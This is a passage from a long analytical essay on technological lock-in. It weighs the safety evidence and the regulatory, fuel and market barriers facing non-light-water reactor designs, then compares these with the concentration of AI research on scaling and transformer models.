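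Most safety claims for new reactors rest on calculations, so a full-power test on a working plant is unusually good evidence. Lyman questions how far the result applies to other conditions and other reactors.

The engineers made the test conditions easier on the reactor. Expansion takes time, so it matters how quickly the flow of sodium stops. EBR-II's main pumps would normally have spun to a halt in 50 seconds. For the first test, the engineers stretched this to 95 seconds and let a smaller auxiliary pump run on battery power. Even so, the fuel got hotter than the safety limit the operators had set. No test in the series combined full power, a normal pump stop and no auxiliary pump.

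EBR-II was also too small to show what would happen in a large reactor if the sodium boiled. Bubbles in the coolant have two opposing effects. Neutrons collide with less sodium and so lose less speed, which makes each one more effective at causing further fissions, especially in plutonium. But more neutrons leak out of the core. In a small core the leakage has the larger effect, so the power falls. In a large one most neutrons pass through more fuel before they reach the edge, so the power usually rises, which boils more sodium and raises the power further. A similar flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. Natrium, a sodium-cooled plant designed by TerraPower and GE Hitachi, would produce 840 MW of heat, more than 13 times as much as EBR-II.

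Light water reactors have some inherent protection because their water is also the moderator. When it boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction slows down. If the fuel melts into a compact mass, the reaction is less likely to restart. Melted fuel in a sodium-cooled reactor could become more reactive as it clumps together. The physicist Hans Bethe and a colleague developed a rough method for estimating the resulting explosion. For reactors like EBR-II and Fermi 1, the estimate was equivalent to several hundred pounds of high explosive. The early calculations assumed that the fuel would clump, but Lyman says researchers have since found plausible ways for this to happen.

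In 1994 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) modelled a severe accident in PRISM, GE's larger successor to the EBR-II design, in which every main pump seized at once and the control rods failed to go in. In the calculation, sodium began boiling throughout the core after about 14 seconds. By 26 seconds the power had tripled and the centres of the fuel pins had passed their melting point. At Fukushima, where the control rods had gone in, core damage began about three hours after the first reactor lost all cooling. The NRC's case is less likely because it requires two separate failures, but it would leave operators no time to respond.

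GE describes PRISM as a reactor that "simply shuts itself down". Lyman replies that expansion reduces the power, but that stopping the chain reaction still takes control rods. Supporters of the reactors dispute his claims. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Arguments against the Versatile Test Reactor undermine America's climate future*, Ted Nordhaus and a colleague call it "categorically false" that Natrium could have a runaway reaction like Chernobyl's. They say the physics of the core would shut the reactor down long before that. The NRC's staff took a middle position in 1994. They found that analyses consistently showed PRISM's passive shutdown working as designed, as long as the sodium did not boil, but they wanted tests on a prototype to confirm it.

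Fire is a simpler hazard, with a long record. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, which the plant boils on the other side of a heat exchanger to make steam. Designers add a second sodium loop between the reactor and the steam generators to keep radioactive sodium away from the water. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium fire in 1995 and hardly ran again. Russia's BN-600 has had many sodium fires but has kept producing power for decades, so operators can manage them. The precautions against sodium cost money, though, and light water plants don't need them.

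### The end of the Integral Fast Reactor

The prototype the NRC wanted was part of an existing plan. EBR-II was the test reactor for Argonne's Integral Fast Reactor programme, which combined a sodium-cooled reactor using metal fuel with a plant next door to recycle the fuel. The energy department had a 20-year schedule that included more fuel tests at EBR-II, accident tests at a separate facility, TREAT, and a full-size PRISM module.

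In 1994 Congress ended the programme at the urging of President Clinton's administration. Opponents repeated the objections made to Clinch River, that the plutonium could be used for weapons and that uranium was plentiful. Supporters replied that the process never fully separated the plutonium. EBR-II and TREAT shut down that year, and nobody built the module.

The dispute was mostly about weapons and money, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the reactor was unsafe. But the cancellation stopped the work that could have settled Lyman's objections. For example, less than 1 per cent of the fuel tested in EBR-II was the plutonium alloy that later breeders would use.

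### Gas-cooled pebble beds: a core that cools by itself

A pebble-bed reactor's fuel consists of tiny particles, each a speck of uranium fuel coated in several protective layers, some of them carbon. Each graphite ball holds thousands of these particles, and hundreds of thousands of balls move slowly through the core while helium flows between them. Well-made particles hold in nearly all their fission products up to about 1,600°C.

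The core also produces little heat for its size. If the helium stops flowing, the graphite absorbs the decay heat and passes it outward to the vessel wall, which loses it to the surroundings. The reactor must be small enough for the heat to escape before the fuel reaches 1,600°C.

This creates an unusually clear safety cost. X-energy plans to run its Xe-100 reactor at 200 MW of heat. Lyman cites a published analysis which found that the fuel could pass 1,700°C if the helium escaped. Staying under 1,600°C would mean reducing the reactor to 165 MW, a loss of

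(200 − 165) / 200 = 17.5 per cent

of its output, in a plant that is already expensive for its size.

In 2023 Chinese engineers tested the principle at the HTR-PM, a power station with two pebble-bed reactors, each able to produce 250 MW of heat. They ran each reactor at 200 MW and then cut the power to its cooling systems. The station's designers at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that both reactors cooled down naturally, with no emergency cooling system. This evidence is stronger than EBR-II's in one respect, because these were working power reactors at the size their builders intended to sell.

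Besides a power cut, another danger is a broken pipe, which would let the helium escape and could let air in. Hot graphite reacts with air, which weakens it and releases heat. Water is worse in some ways, because it produces flammable gases and slows neutrons, which can make the power jump. Experts disagree about whether reactor-grade graphite can go on burning by itself. Some American researchers say this is physically impossible, while France's nuclear safety institute says a graphite fire cannot be ruled out.

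Pebble beds have also been hotter than their designers expected. At the AVR, a German test reactor, researchers had calculated a maximum fuel temperature of 1,070°C. To check this, they sent unfuelled balls through the core. Each ball contained wires that melted at different temperatures, up to 1,280°C. Every wire melted in a significant number of the balls. Researchers later estimated that the peak might have been 1,420°C, 350 degrees above the calculation. If a designer calculated an accident peak of 1,600°C and was wrong by the same amount, the fuel would be far above the temperatures at which it reliably holds its fission products.

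Tests of the fuel have had mixed results. The HTR-PM's fuel released little at about 1,600°C, but more than 5 per cent of its caesium-137 at 1,770°C. One American sample released nearly 10 per cent of its strontium-90 at 1,600°C. Fuel quality matters a great deal. American fuel in earlier reactors released fission gases at 1,000 times the rate of German fuel, probably because more of its particles were defective.

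Developers argue that the coatings make each particle its own containment, so a plant doesn't need the strong, leak-tight building that surrounds a light water reactor. Lyman thinks leaving out the building could cancel out the benefit of the fuel. He has a point, because better coatings don't necessarily make a plant safer if they replace another barrier. Still, he accepts that the design has attractive safety features, and he considers it undecided whether the design is more or less safe overall than a light water reactor.

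### What light water borrowed

The established design improved while its rivals were waiting for tests. In the AP1000, Westinghouse replaced many emergency pumps with gravity and natural circulation. If the plant loses power, water flows down into the reactor from a tank inside the containment building. Steam condenses on the building's steel inner shell, and the water runs back for reuse. Water from another tank on the roof wets the outside of the shell, and rising air carries the heat away. The roof tank can supply water for three days before somebody has to refill it. Some of the valves need a battery-powered signal to open, which puts them in the IAEA's lowest category of passive system.

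Engineers compare such plants by their core-damage frequency, an estimate of how often an accident will damage the reactor core. Westinghouse put this at about 5 in 10 million per year for the AP1000, while typical estimates for older American plants are a few in 100,000. By these estimates, the AP1000 is roughly a hundred times safer.

To get these figures, analysts list the events that could start an accident and multiply the chance of each by the chance that every protection against it fails. The result depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two cooling systems, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times it has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times:

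1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If a flood knocks out both systems one time in 10,000, the chance of losing them together is about 100 times higher than the first calculation gave, however reliable each system is. At Fukushima the tsunami disabled the power supply, nearly all the batteries and the equipment that distributed electricity.

AP1000s haven't run long enough to check the estimate either. The first began producing power in 2018, and the six running by 2024 have fewer than 50 years of operation combined. If the true frequency of core damage were once in 1,000 years of operation, about 2,000 times Westinghouse's figure, they would still have had roughly a 95 per cent chance of no core damage so far. So the case for the AP1000's safety also depends partly on calculations, although its fuel and much of its equipment are of types used for decades.

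The changes don't make light-water reactors inherently safe. The coolant is still under high pressure, and the fuel will still melt if nothing cools it. But passive cooling deals directly with the loss of power that caused the Fukushima meltdowns. Lyman thinks light-water reactors can adopt nearly all the improvements that developers claim for other designs. The changes have been expensive. The cost of the two AP1000s in Georgia had doubled by 2021, and construction was taking more than twice as long as planned.

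### A verdict on each design

Lyman (2021), in *UCS Perspectives on NRC Licensing of Advanced Reactors and Fuels*, told the NRC that his research did not support the idea that any design he considered offered the larger safety margins the NRC expects of advanced reactors. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence for new plants. Whether the rejected designs were safer than the light water plants utilities were buying in the 1960s and 1970s is a separate question, and the answer varies by design.

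**It is unproven whether molten salt reactors would have been safer overall**, because one small experiment can't establish that, however well it ran. The design removes the hazard of high-pressure coolant, but some of the most dangerous fission products leave the fuel during normal operation, and the salt has to drain quickly in an emergency. The Oak Ridge breeder would also have had a chemical plant full of radioactive salt beside the reactor.

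**Sodium-cooled reactors were probably not safer at the size the AEC wanted.** EBR-II survived two failures at full power without using its control rods, and a small reactor with metal fuel might well be safer than an older light water plant in a loss of cooling. But the AEC wanted large plutonium-fueled breeders, in which boiling sodium would tend to raise the power and the risk of fire would remain.

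**A gas-cooled pebble bed reactor is safer against a loss of cooling if it is small.** The HTR-PM tests are the best physical evidence for any of the three designs, though they don't show what happens when air or water gets in. The gas-cooled reactors that lost to light water were different. Fort St. Vrain was larger and relied on powered circulation to remove its decay heat. Later designers kept their reactors small partly because of trouble with such systems. Most of the gas graphite reactors in Cowan's argument used carbon dioxide and metal-clad fuel, so tests on coated particles don't show whether those reactors were safer.

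## Rules, fuel and skills built around the incumbent

The US Navy's head start, the fixed-price contracts and Milton Shaw's preference for sodium all date from between 1950 and the mid-1970s. If nothing else had favoured water-cooled reactors, another design could have competed again later on its merits. The fourth premise, that the loss was hard to reverse, therefore requires a cause that still operates today.

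Gregory Unruh, writing about fossil fuels in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), argued that a technology and the institutions around it develop together and hold each other in place. He called the combination a "techno-institutional complex". In his main example, regulators let electric utilities earn a return on the power stations they built, so the utilities built more of them. Larger stations made electricity cheaper, customers used more of it, and the regulators approved further building. Besides the increasing returns that come from using a machine, Unruh's account includes laws, training and finance, which a rival can't acquire by building a better machine.

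Almost every industry has rules and suppliers, so this account is easy to apply too loosely. In nuclear power, four possible causes can be checked separately: safety rules, supply chains, trained people, and buyers' caution.

### Licensing rules written for water

In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission proposed general design criteria that would have guided applicants for every type of reactor. The narrower final version, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, was adopted in 1971. It set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those the commission had already licensed, and offered only guidance for other types. That wording was still in force in August 2026, according to *Appendix A to Part 50*, CustomsMobile's copy of the current regulations.

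Many of the criteria deal with the hazards of hot water under pressure. They define a loss of coolant as a break in the pressurized piping, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. They require emergency core cooling, an essentially leak-tight containment, and an outside power line available within seconds of such a break. These requirements are sensible for a light water reactor but make less sense for a molten salt reactor, which drains its fuel in an emergency, or a small pebble bed reactor, which can cool without electricity.

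An applicant with such a design had to write its own principal criteria and persuade the regulator to accept them. It then had to comply with each detailed regulation or apply for an exemption. Holcomb and Tano Retamales expect this to take substantial effort for a molten salt breeder, even though they think its safety features would make the basic case easier to prove. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

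These rules made different designs slower and more expensive to license but did not forbid them. The AEC licensed Fort St. Vrain, for example. Licensing could also be slow for water-cooled designs. The NRC took almost 42 months to review an application from NuScale for a small light water reactor.

### What Part 53 changes

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. The result, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Part 53 is optional, so an applicant can still use Part 50, which has separate permits for construction and operation, or Part 52, which combines them.

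Under Part 53, the applicant starts from the design, works out what could go wrong, and shows that the protections are good enough. The NRC's *Part 53* lists several older requirements that no longer apply automatically. One is the single failure criterion, under which designers must assume that a component important to safety will fail, however unlikely that is. Another change lets a set of barriers take the place of a containment building, which matters to developers who rely on coated fuel particles. Applicants can also propose their own staffing levels.

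The new rules also loosen the financial requirement for applicants. Campbell (2026) points out in *Navigating Nuclear* that applicants under the older rules had to show that they had the money to build and run a plant, or could reasonably expect to get it. Under Part 53 they only have to appear financially qualified. This should help start-ups, which have no electricity customers to charge.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* welcomes the rule but says it does not reduce the burden of proof. The rule also does not clearly define "safe enough", so applicants will probably fall back on established benchmarks. A full risk assessment needs failure rates, which come from operating experience, and a new design has hardly any. The final version of the rule solves this circular problem, because the NRC now accepts other systematic methods instead.

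In July 2026 the NRC also proposed rewriting Parts 50 and 52, and Nieh hoped to give the commission a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

### Fuel that nobody makes without orders

Light water reactors run on uranium with up to about 5 per cent uranium-235. Many of their rivals need high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which has between 5 and 20 per cent. Sodium-cooled fast reactors need more uranium-235 because they do not slow their neutrons. Small reactors need more because they lose more neutrons through their surface. Pebble-bed reactors need more enriched fuel because the coatings and graphite in the pebbles leave less room for uranium.

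The extra enrichment is a fairly small step physically. Ignoring losses, one kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in

- 1 / 0.007 = 143 kg of natural uranium,
- 1 / 0.05 = 20 kg of uranium enriched to 5 per cent,
- 1 / 0.20 = 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

Making ordinary reactor fuel from natural uranium means removing 123 kg of unwanted material for each kilogram of uranium-235, and enriching that fuel to 20 per cent means removing only another 15 kg. But a smaller amount of the more enriched material can start a chain reaction, so it needs different equipment and containers, and a plant licensed to handle it. No company will pay for that plant without firm orders, and a reactor developer can't place large orders before selling reactors. Buyers hesitate to order a reactor that may have no fuel.

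TerraPower had planned to buy the first fuel for Natrium, its sodium-cooled plant, from Russia, the only commercial supplier of the fuel it needed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, TerraPower gave up that plan and announced a delay of at least two years. The incumbent's supply chain would also shape the design of a rival under a proposal by Holcomb and Tano Retamales, who in 2025 still described American capacity to enrich above 10 per cent as extremely limited. They suggest starting a molten salt breeder on uranium enriched to between 5 and 10 per cent, which is easier to get, although the reactor would then take longer to make spare fuel for other reactors.

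Some developers avoid the problem by keeping to water-cooled designs. Last Energy's small pressurized water reactor uses standard fuel from an established commercial supply chain, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026). Others have started to order HALEU. Antares, which is developing a very small reactor, signed a contract in September 2026 for several years' supply.

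### Trained people

An engineer who has spent 20 years on water-cooled reactors knows how their pumps wear and which calculations to distrust. Nobody has comparable experience with a commercial molten salt plant. The US Navy also trains operators on pressurized water reactors, and many of them later work for utilities. Developers of other reactor types have to train their own staff. Oklo, which plans a fast reactor, intends to use a small test reactor in Texas partly to train staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026).

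The regulator needs such people too. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had been losing its most senior and experienced staff. A flexible rule such as Part 53 relies more on reviewers' judgement than a checklist does, so these losses could slow down the designs the rule was meant to help.

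Skill is probably the weakest of the four causes, since much of it carries over to new designs. Bechtel, the engineering company that finished the two AP1000s in Georgia, also did the early construction work on Natrium.

### Utilities that wanted safer plants and the same technology

In the early 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, asked nuclear executives what they would want from a new plant. The Three Mile Island accident was recent, and orders for new plants had stopped. According to Vine, the executives demanded safer, simpler designs and accepted that larger safety margins would raise the capital cost, expecting to recover the extra cost through fewer shutdowns and cheaper maintenance. But they rejected every option that departed radically from proven technology. They wanted light water reactors with passive safety systems, and the development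 programme that followed led to the new American designs that companies were trying to license when Vine wrote in 2011.

So these buyers did care about safety, at least where it also protected their investment. Their refusal to switch was reasonable from their position, because Fort St. Vrain was running badly at the time and a utility with a few large plants can't spread the risk of a bad one. But if every utility waits for another to go first, a rival design never gets the operating record that would persuade any of them. This is the private buyer's problem in Cowan's model. Holcomb and Tano Retamales think the lack of a successful commercial precedent is perhaps the largest obstacle to investment in advanced reactors.

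### The cap on liability

The Price-Anderson Act limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. Congress passed it in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The government promised another $500 million and capped liability at the combined $560 million. An Atomic Energy Commission study published the same year estimated that a reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

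Today the operators pay for the whole scheme. As of 2024, each site carried $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Above that, Congress would decide who pays.

Suppose a severe accident would do $100 billion of damage to outsiders. One design has such an accident once in 10,000 years of operation, and a safer one has it once in 100,000. The expected damage per plant is

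$100 billion / 10,000 = $10 million a year, and $100 billion / 100,000 = $1 million a year.

The safer design is worth $9 million a year to the public. With liability capped at $16 billion, it saves the industry only $1.44 million a year, by cutting expected payments from $1.6 million to $160,000. Most of this saving goes to the owners of other reactors, because they would pay most of the industry's share after an accident.

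The cap covers every type of reactor, so it can't explain why light water beat gas graphite, but it does weaken one reason to pay for a safer design of any kind. Its defenders can fairly reply that without it there might have been no private nuclear plants at all, and that a new design needs the protection more than an old one.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

There is now a rough test of the fourth premise. Demand for electricity is rising, partly because of data centres, and the US government is openly trying to help new designs. If lock-in were complete, rival designs would make no progress even under these conditions.

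| Project | Design | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Power's Hermes, Tennessee | Molten salt coolant with solid fuel; a test reactor that makes no electricity | Permit in 2023; construction began in 2024 |
| TerraPower's Natrium, Wyoming | Sodium-cooled fast reactor, 345 MW | Permit and start of construction in 2026; due in service in 2031 |
| X-energy's plant for Dow, Texas | Gas-cooled pebble bed | Construction permit in 2026 |
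| Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), Clinch River | Boiling water reactor, the BWRX-300 | Construction permit in 2026; no construction date announced |
| Energy Department's pilot programmes | Very small reactors of several types | Five had sustained a chain reaction |

The NRC has been less of a barrier than its critics expected. X-energy's permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years and the third for an advanced reactor in 2026, according to the NRC (2026). TerraPower, X-energy and TVA all applied under Part 50, before Part 53 existed. Their experience shows that a company with enough money can get a different design approved under rules written for water-cooled reactors. TerraPower had unusual help, though, because the Energy Department had agreed to pay up to half the cost of its Natrium reactor, as much as $2 billion.

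A reactor with permits can still be delayed. TerraPower first aimed to finish Natrium in 2028, and the fuel problem accounts for at least two years of its three-year delay. In September 2026 Bechtel, the lead contractor, decided to leave before the main phase of construction. *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that TerraPower will seek new bids, and *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) says the company is keeping its 2031 date. Neither company has given a detailed reason for the split, so blaming the sodium design would be a guess.

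TVA, the only utility to get one of the 2026 permits, chose a light-water reactor. T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* describes the project, which is on the site where Congress stopped the sodium breeder in 1983. TerraPower is a developer building its own first plant, and X-energy's customer is a chemical company that wants heat as well as power. The preference that executives expressed in the survey seems to have lasted for more than 40 years.

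The Energy Department's pilot programme removed the NRC from the process. Companies paid for their own test reactors and built them under the department's authority. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that three reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, and four did. The first, built by Antares, took less than ten months from the company's selection. By 22 November a fifth had followed, and two other designs had reached criticality at a government centre in Nevada, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026).

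This was much faster than NRC licensing, but it was also a much easier task. The Department of Energy (2026) describes the fourth test, by Aalo Atomics, as a "zero-power" demonstration, meaning the reactor made almost no heat. The Chicago reactor also made almost no heat in 1942. Corrosion, leaks and worn equipment, which troubled sodium and molten salt plants, appear only after long running at high temperature. Antares has already dismantled its test reactor, and its plan to run a successor at full power for six months in 2027 will provide a more informative test.

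Lock-in looks strong but incomplete. Fuel has caused the clearest delay. Licensing took time and money but didn't stop any of the projects in the table. Utilities remain cautious, though other kinds of buyer have come forward. Getting this far also took federal money and a presidential order, which is roughly what David meant by an outside shock.

### Prudence or lock-in?

Strict treatment of an unfamiliar reactor may well be simple prudence. Designers have been wrong about their own plants, as they were about the fuel temperatures in Germany's AVR. In January 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's first application for a commercial reactor because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. A regulator would be failing at its job if it approved such an application to be fair to newcomers.

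The same concern has come up over an NRC rule, completed in October 2026, that lets commercial applicants reuse test data from Energy Department and military projects. Sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state bodies in Oregon and New York. Opponents argued that some of the data might be classified and that the two departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that its safety standards had not changed.

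A safety requirement is prudent when it addresses a hazard the design actually has. In 1994 the NRC's staff asked for a prototype of PRISM because they were concerned about boiling sodium, a real danger of that design. Requiring emergency power within seconds at a plant that cools itself would address a danger the plant may not have. Part 53 keeps the first kind of requirement and is meant to drop the second, so it can reduce lock-in without making it easier for dangerous designs to be approved.

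Light water reactors were treated less strictly when they were new than rival designs are today. Utilities ordered plants far larger than any with an operating record, and many of those were already running or under construction when the AEC held its 1972 hearings on emergency cooling. The industry learned from problems while it was selling electricity. A rival today has to produce much more of its evidence before it can sell any electricity, and the first company to do so pays for knowledge that its competitors can partly reuse. Lowering the standard would be a poor remedy because the public would bear the risk. Government funding for a prototype would remove much of the disadvantage, but Congress ended that funding for sodium-cooled reactors in 1994.

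## Why AI research concentrates on scaling

According to the first half of the fifth premise, the causes that helped light water reactors also act on AI. There are clear similarities. The US Navy paid for much of the early work on water-cooled reactors because it wanted submarines, and video game players paid for the chips later used to train neural networks. But scaling, which relies mainly on adding computing power, data and parameters, has also kept producing better models. A method that works this well would attract most of the field even without lock-in.

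### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which struggled for decades until suitable hardware and software became available.

A neural network is built in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum. When the network handles many inputs at once, most of the work is multiplying one large table, or matrix, by another. Two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produce a third with a million entries, and each entry takes 1,000 multiplications:

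1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion multiplications

No entry depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could work them all out at the same time.

An ordinary computer processor handles complicated instructions well, but it carries them out largely in sequence and has to move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. Hooker says this made it impractical to train networks with many layers. A graphics chip has many simple units that do the same arithmetic in parallel, because drawing a video game requires it. Researchers began using these chips for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

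The ideas behind neural networks were much older than the chips used to run them. Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter, to 1963, and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Meanwhile, most AI researchers wrote logical rules by hand in the programming languages LISP and Prolog. These languages suited rules but made neural networks awkward to build. Most of the specialized AI computers that companies and governments built in the 1980s and early 1990s were also designed for logic.

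Hooker worries that today's chips hold back newer ideas. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, were meant to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of an object's parts better. Barham and Isard reported in 2019 that the design ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips tuned for matrix multiplication. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have paying users. Reactor developers have a similar problem with enriched fuel, which nobody will make without firm orders. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips built for current language models could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time.

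It is hard to show that hardware kept researchers from a better method. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily test whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines, the same difficulty Liebowitz and Margolis raised about steam cars. Her main example, neural networks, also came back after decades of neglect. This was a long delay rather than permanent lock-in, although it took a market unrelated to AI to end it.

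Hooker also doubted in 2020 that scaling could continue for long. She pointed to two versions of an image-recognition network whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points, though one had nearly twice as many parameters as the other. She compared building ever larger networks to building "a ladder to the moon". Her forecast has held up badly, because language models have since improved greatly with scale, but her point about chips doesn't depend on it.

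### Shared tools and skills

Chips are only one of the things a rival design lacks. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves of "unification" in AI research. In the first, around 2015, deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, marginalized most other methods in research on images and language. Researchers no longer had to work out by hand which features of the data mattered for each new kind of problem. The second wave came with the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation, and others soon used it for images, speech and protein structures.

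Each wave made the same approach easier to use again. Someone who works on images can now reuse much of a paper about language, because both fields use the same architecture. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe the standard software libraries as effectively engines for backpropagation. A researcher who stays with the usual approach can build on all of this, while one who abandons backpropagation has to write new software before finding out whether the idea works. These are increasing returns, much as Arthur described them, and Fishman and Hancox-Li list path dependence among the risks.

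Fishman and Hancox-Li also give two examples to show that the cost of new tools is only a partial explanation. The first is spiking networks, which imitate the way brain cells respond only when their inputs change. These networks use much less energy but run poorly on standard chips, and they have never caught on. The second is transforming each input to an artificial neuron before adding the inputs together, as real brain cells do. Researchers have not widely adopted this either, though in many cases it would take one changed line of code. The cost of new tools could explain the first failure but hardly the second. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute the second to pragmatism, since researchers pursue what works and have little interest in whether it resembles the brain.

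### Has AI research become narrower?

If scaling were crowding out other approaches, the range of published research should shrink. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) tried to measure this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, which cites Cowan's account of the light water reactor as a warning. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before formal review. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into several hundred topics. The data ended in August 2020.

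They measured diversity in three ways. The first, balance, looks at how evenly papers are spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher figure means more concentration. With four equal topics it gives

4 × 0.25² = 0.25

while a field with one topic at 70 per cent and three at 10 per cent gives

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

The Rao-Stirling measure also counts how different the topics are, so a field divided between neural networks and logic scores higher than one divided between two kinds of neural network. The Weitzman measure uses only the differences between topics and ignores how large each topic is, so a few small, unusual topics can keep it high.

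On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues used other ways to identify AI papers or sort them into topics, though some of these checks showed a decline.

This is better evidence that research stopped widening than that it narrowed. A count of topics can also miss a fall in the number of methods, which is the change that matters most here. If researchers apply the same kind of network to X-rays, street scenes and legal documents, they cover more topics with fewer methods. The rise after 2012, when deep learning was spreading into new fields, may partly reflect this.

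Companies appear to concentrate on fewer topics than universities. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. The difference is less certain for individual organisations. In a comparison of 188 organisations that adjusted for how much each one published, companies were narrower by a statistically significant margin in only five of 18 estimates. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organisations.

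Company papers also have more influence. They received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for other papers, and still received about twice as many after adjusting for topic, year and the number of authors or institutions. Klinger and colleagues suggest that companies may be steering other researchers towards their own interests, but say they cannot establish this from their data. Company papers could also be cited more because they are good papers on a method that works.

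A more recent count shows how quickly research on language models grew. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences by keyword. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 out of 19,800 did, so the share rose from under 4 per cent to 19 per cent in three years. The number of papers without such a keyword also nearly doubled over those three years, from about 8,400 to 16,080.

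The same figures suggest that AI researchers can change direction much faster than utilities can. Khanbayov and Kurban found that major topics often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. The number of papers on diffusion models, which generate images, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. These changes were fairly easy, though, because the new topics also used neural networks and could run on the same chips.

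Counts like these need some caution. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. In health and life sciences, it found an apparent fall in diversity after 2022, but much of that fall disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases. The papers had become more similar mainly in format, and less so in subject.

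### What Google DeepMind expects

Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has published its reasons for expecting the current approach to stay ahead. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for AI that can match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they consider plausible by 2030. They make three claims about rivals to the current approach.

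The first is that the current paradigm has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. The cost of training a leading model grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, which over eight years comes to

2.4⁸ ≈ 1,100 times

If costs kept growing at that rate, a leading model in 2026 would cost nearly six times as much to train as one in 2024. Companies have to commit this money well in advance, and a new paradigm could not use the equipment it buys as efficiently. Universities and companies have also trained a large workforce in the skills the current approach needs.

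Shah and colleagues claim that continued progress reduces the incentive to invest in anything else. Unproven methods are riskier and take longer to pay off, and a successful one could leave companies with expensive equipment they no longer need. They acknowledge that if the cost of leading models keeps rising, a method that gives the same results for less becomes more valuable, but they still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

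Their last claim is that no mature alternative shows similar promise. This is easier to defend than it sounds, because they define the current paradigm broadly enough to include any system that gains its abilities through learning and search, using large amounts of computing power and data. Their examples of alternatives are systems that make little use of learning, and copies of human brains in software. By this definition, most of the start-ups now trying to replace language models are working within the current paradigm. The claim could therefore be true even if language models later lost to another kind of neural network.

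Shah and colleagues use these claims to decide which safety research to do. They concentrate on measures that developers can quickly add to today's training methods, because powerful systems may arrive soon and will probably be built in the current way. They accept that other approaches to safety might offer stronger guarantees, but doubt these will be ready in time. They say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm took over.

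This is a reasonable choice for a laboratory that expects to build such systems within a few years, but it gives language models another advantage as the established design. The plan includes safeguards such as monitors that check a model's output and limits on what it can access. Each year of this work makes language models safer to use and teaches researchers more about how they fail. A rival that was safer in principle would have to compete with a language model with these protections already in place, much as new reactor designs now compete with the AP1000 rather than the plants of the 1960s.

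### Rules that burden the leader

Regulation helped lock in established nuclear reactor designs, but it seems to work differently in AI. American reactor rules assumed water cooling, which made other designs harder to license. The main AI rules also assume the dominant approach, but they place extra duties on it. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American order that President Trump revoked in 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶.

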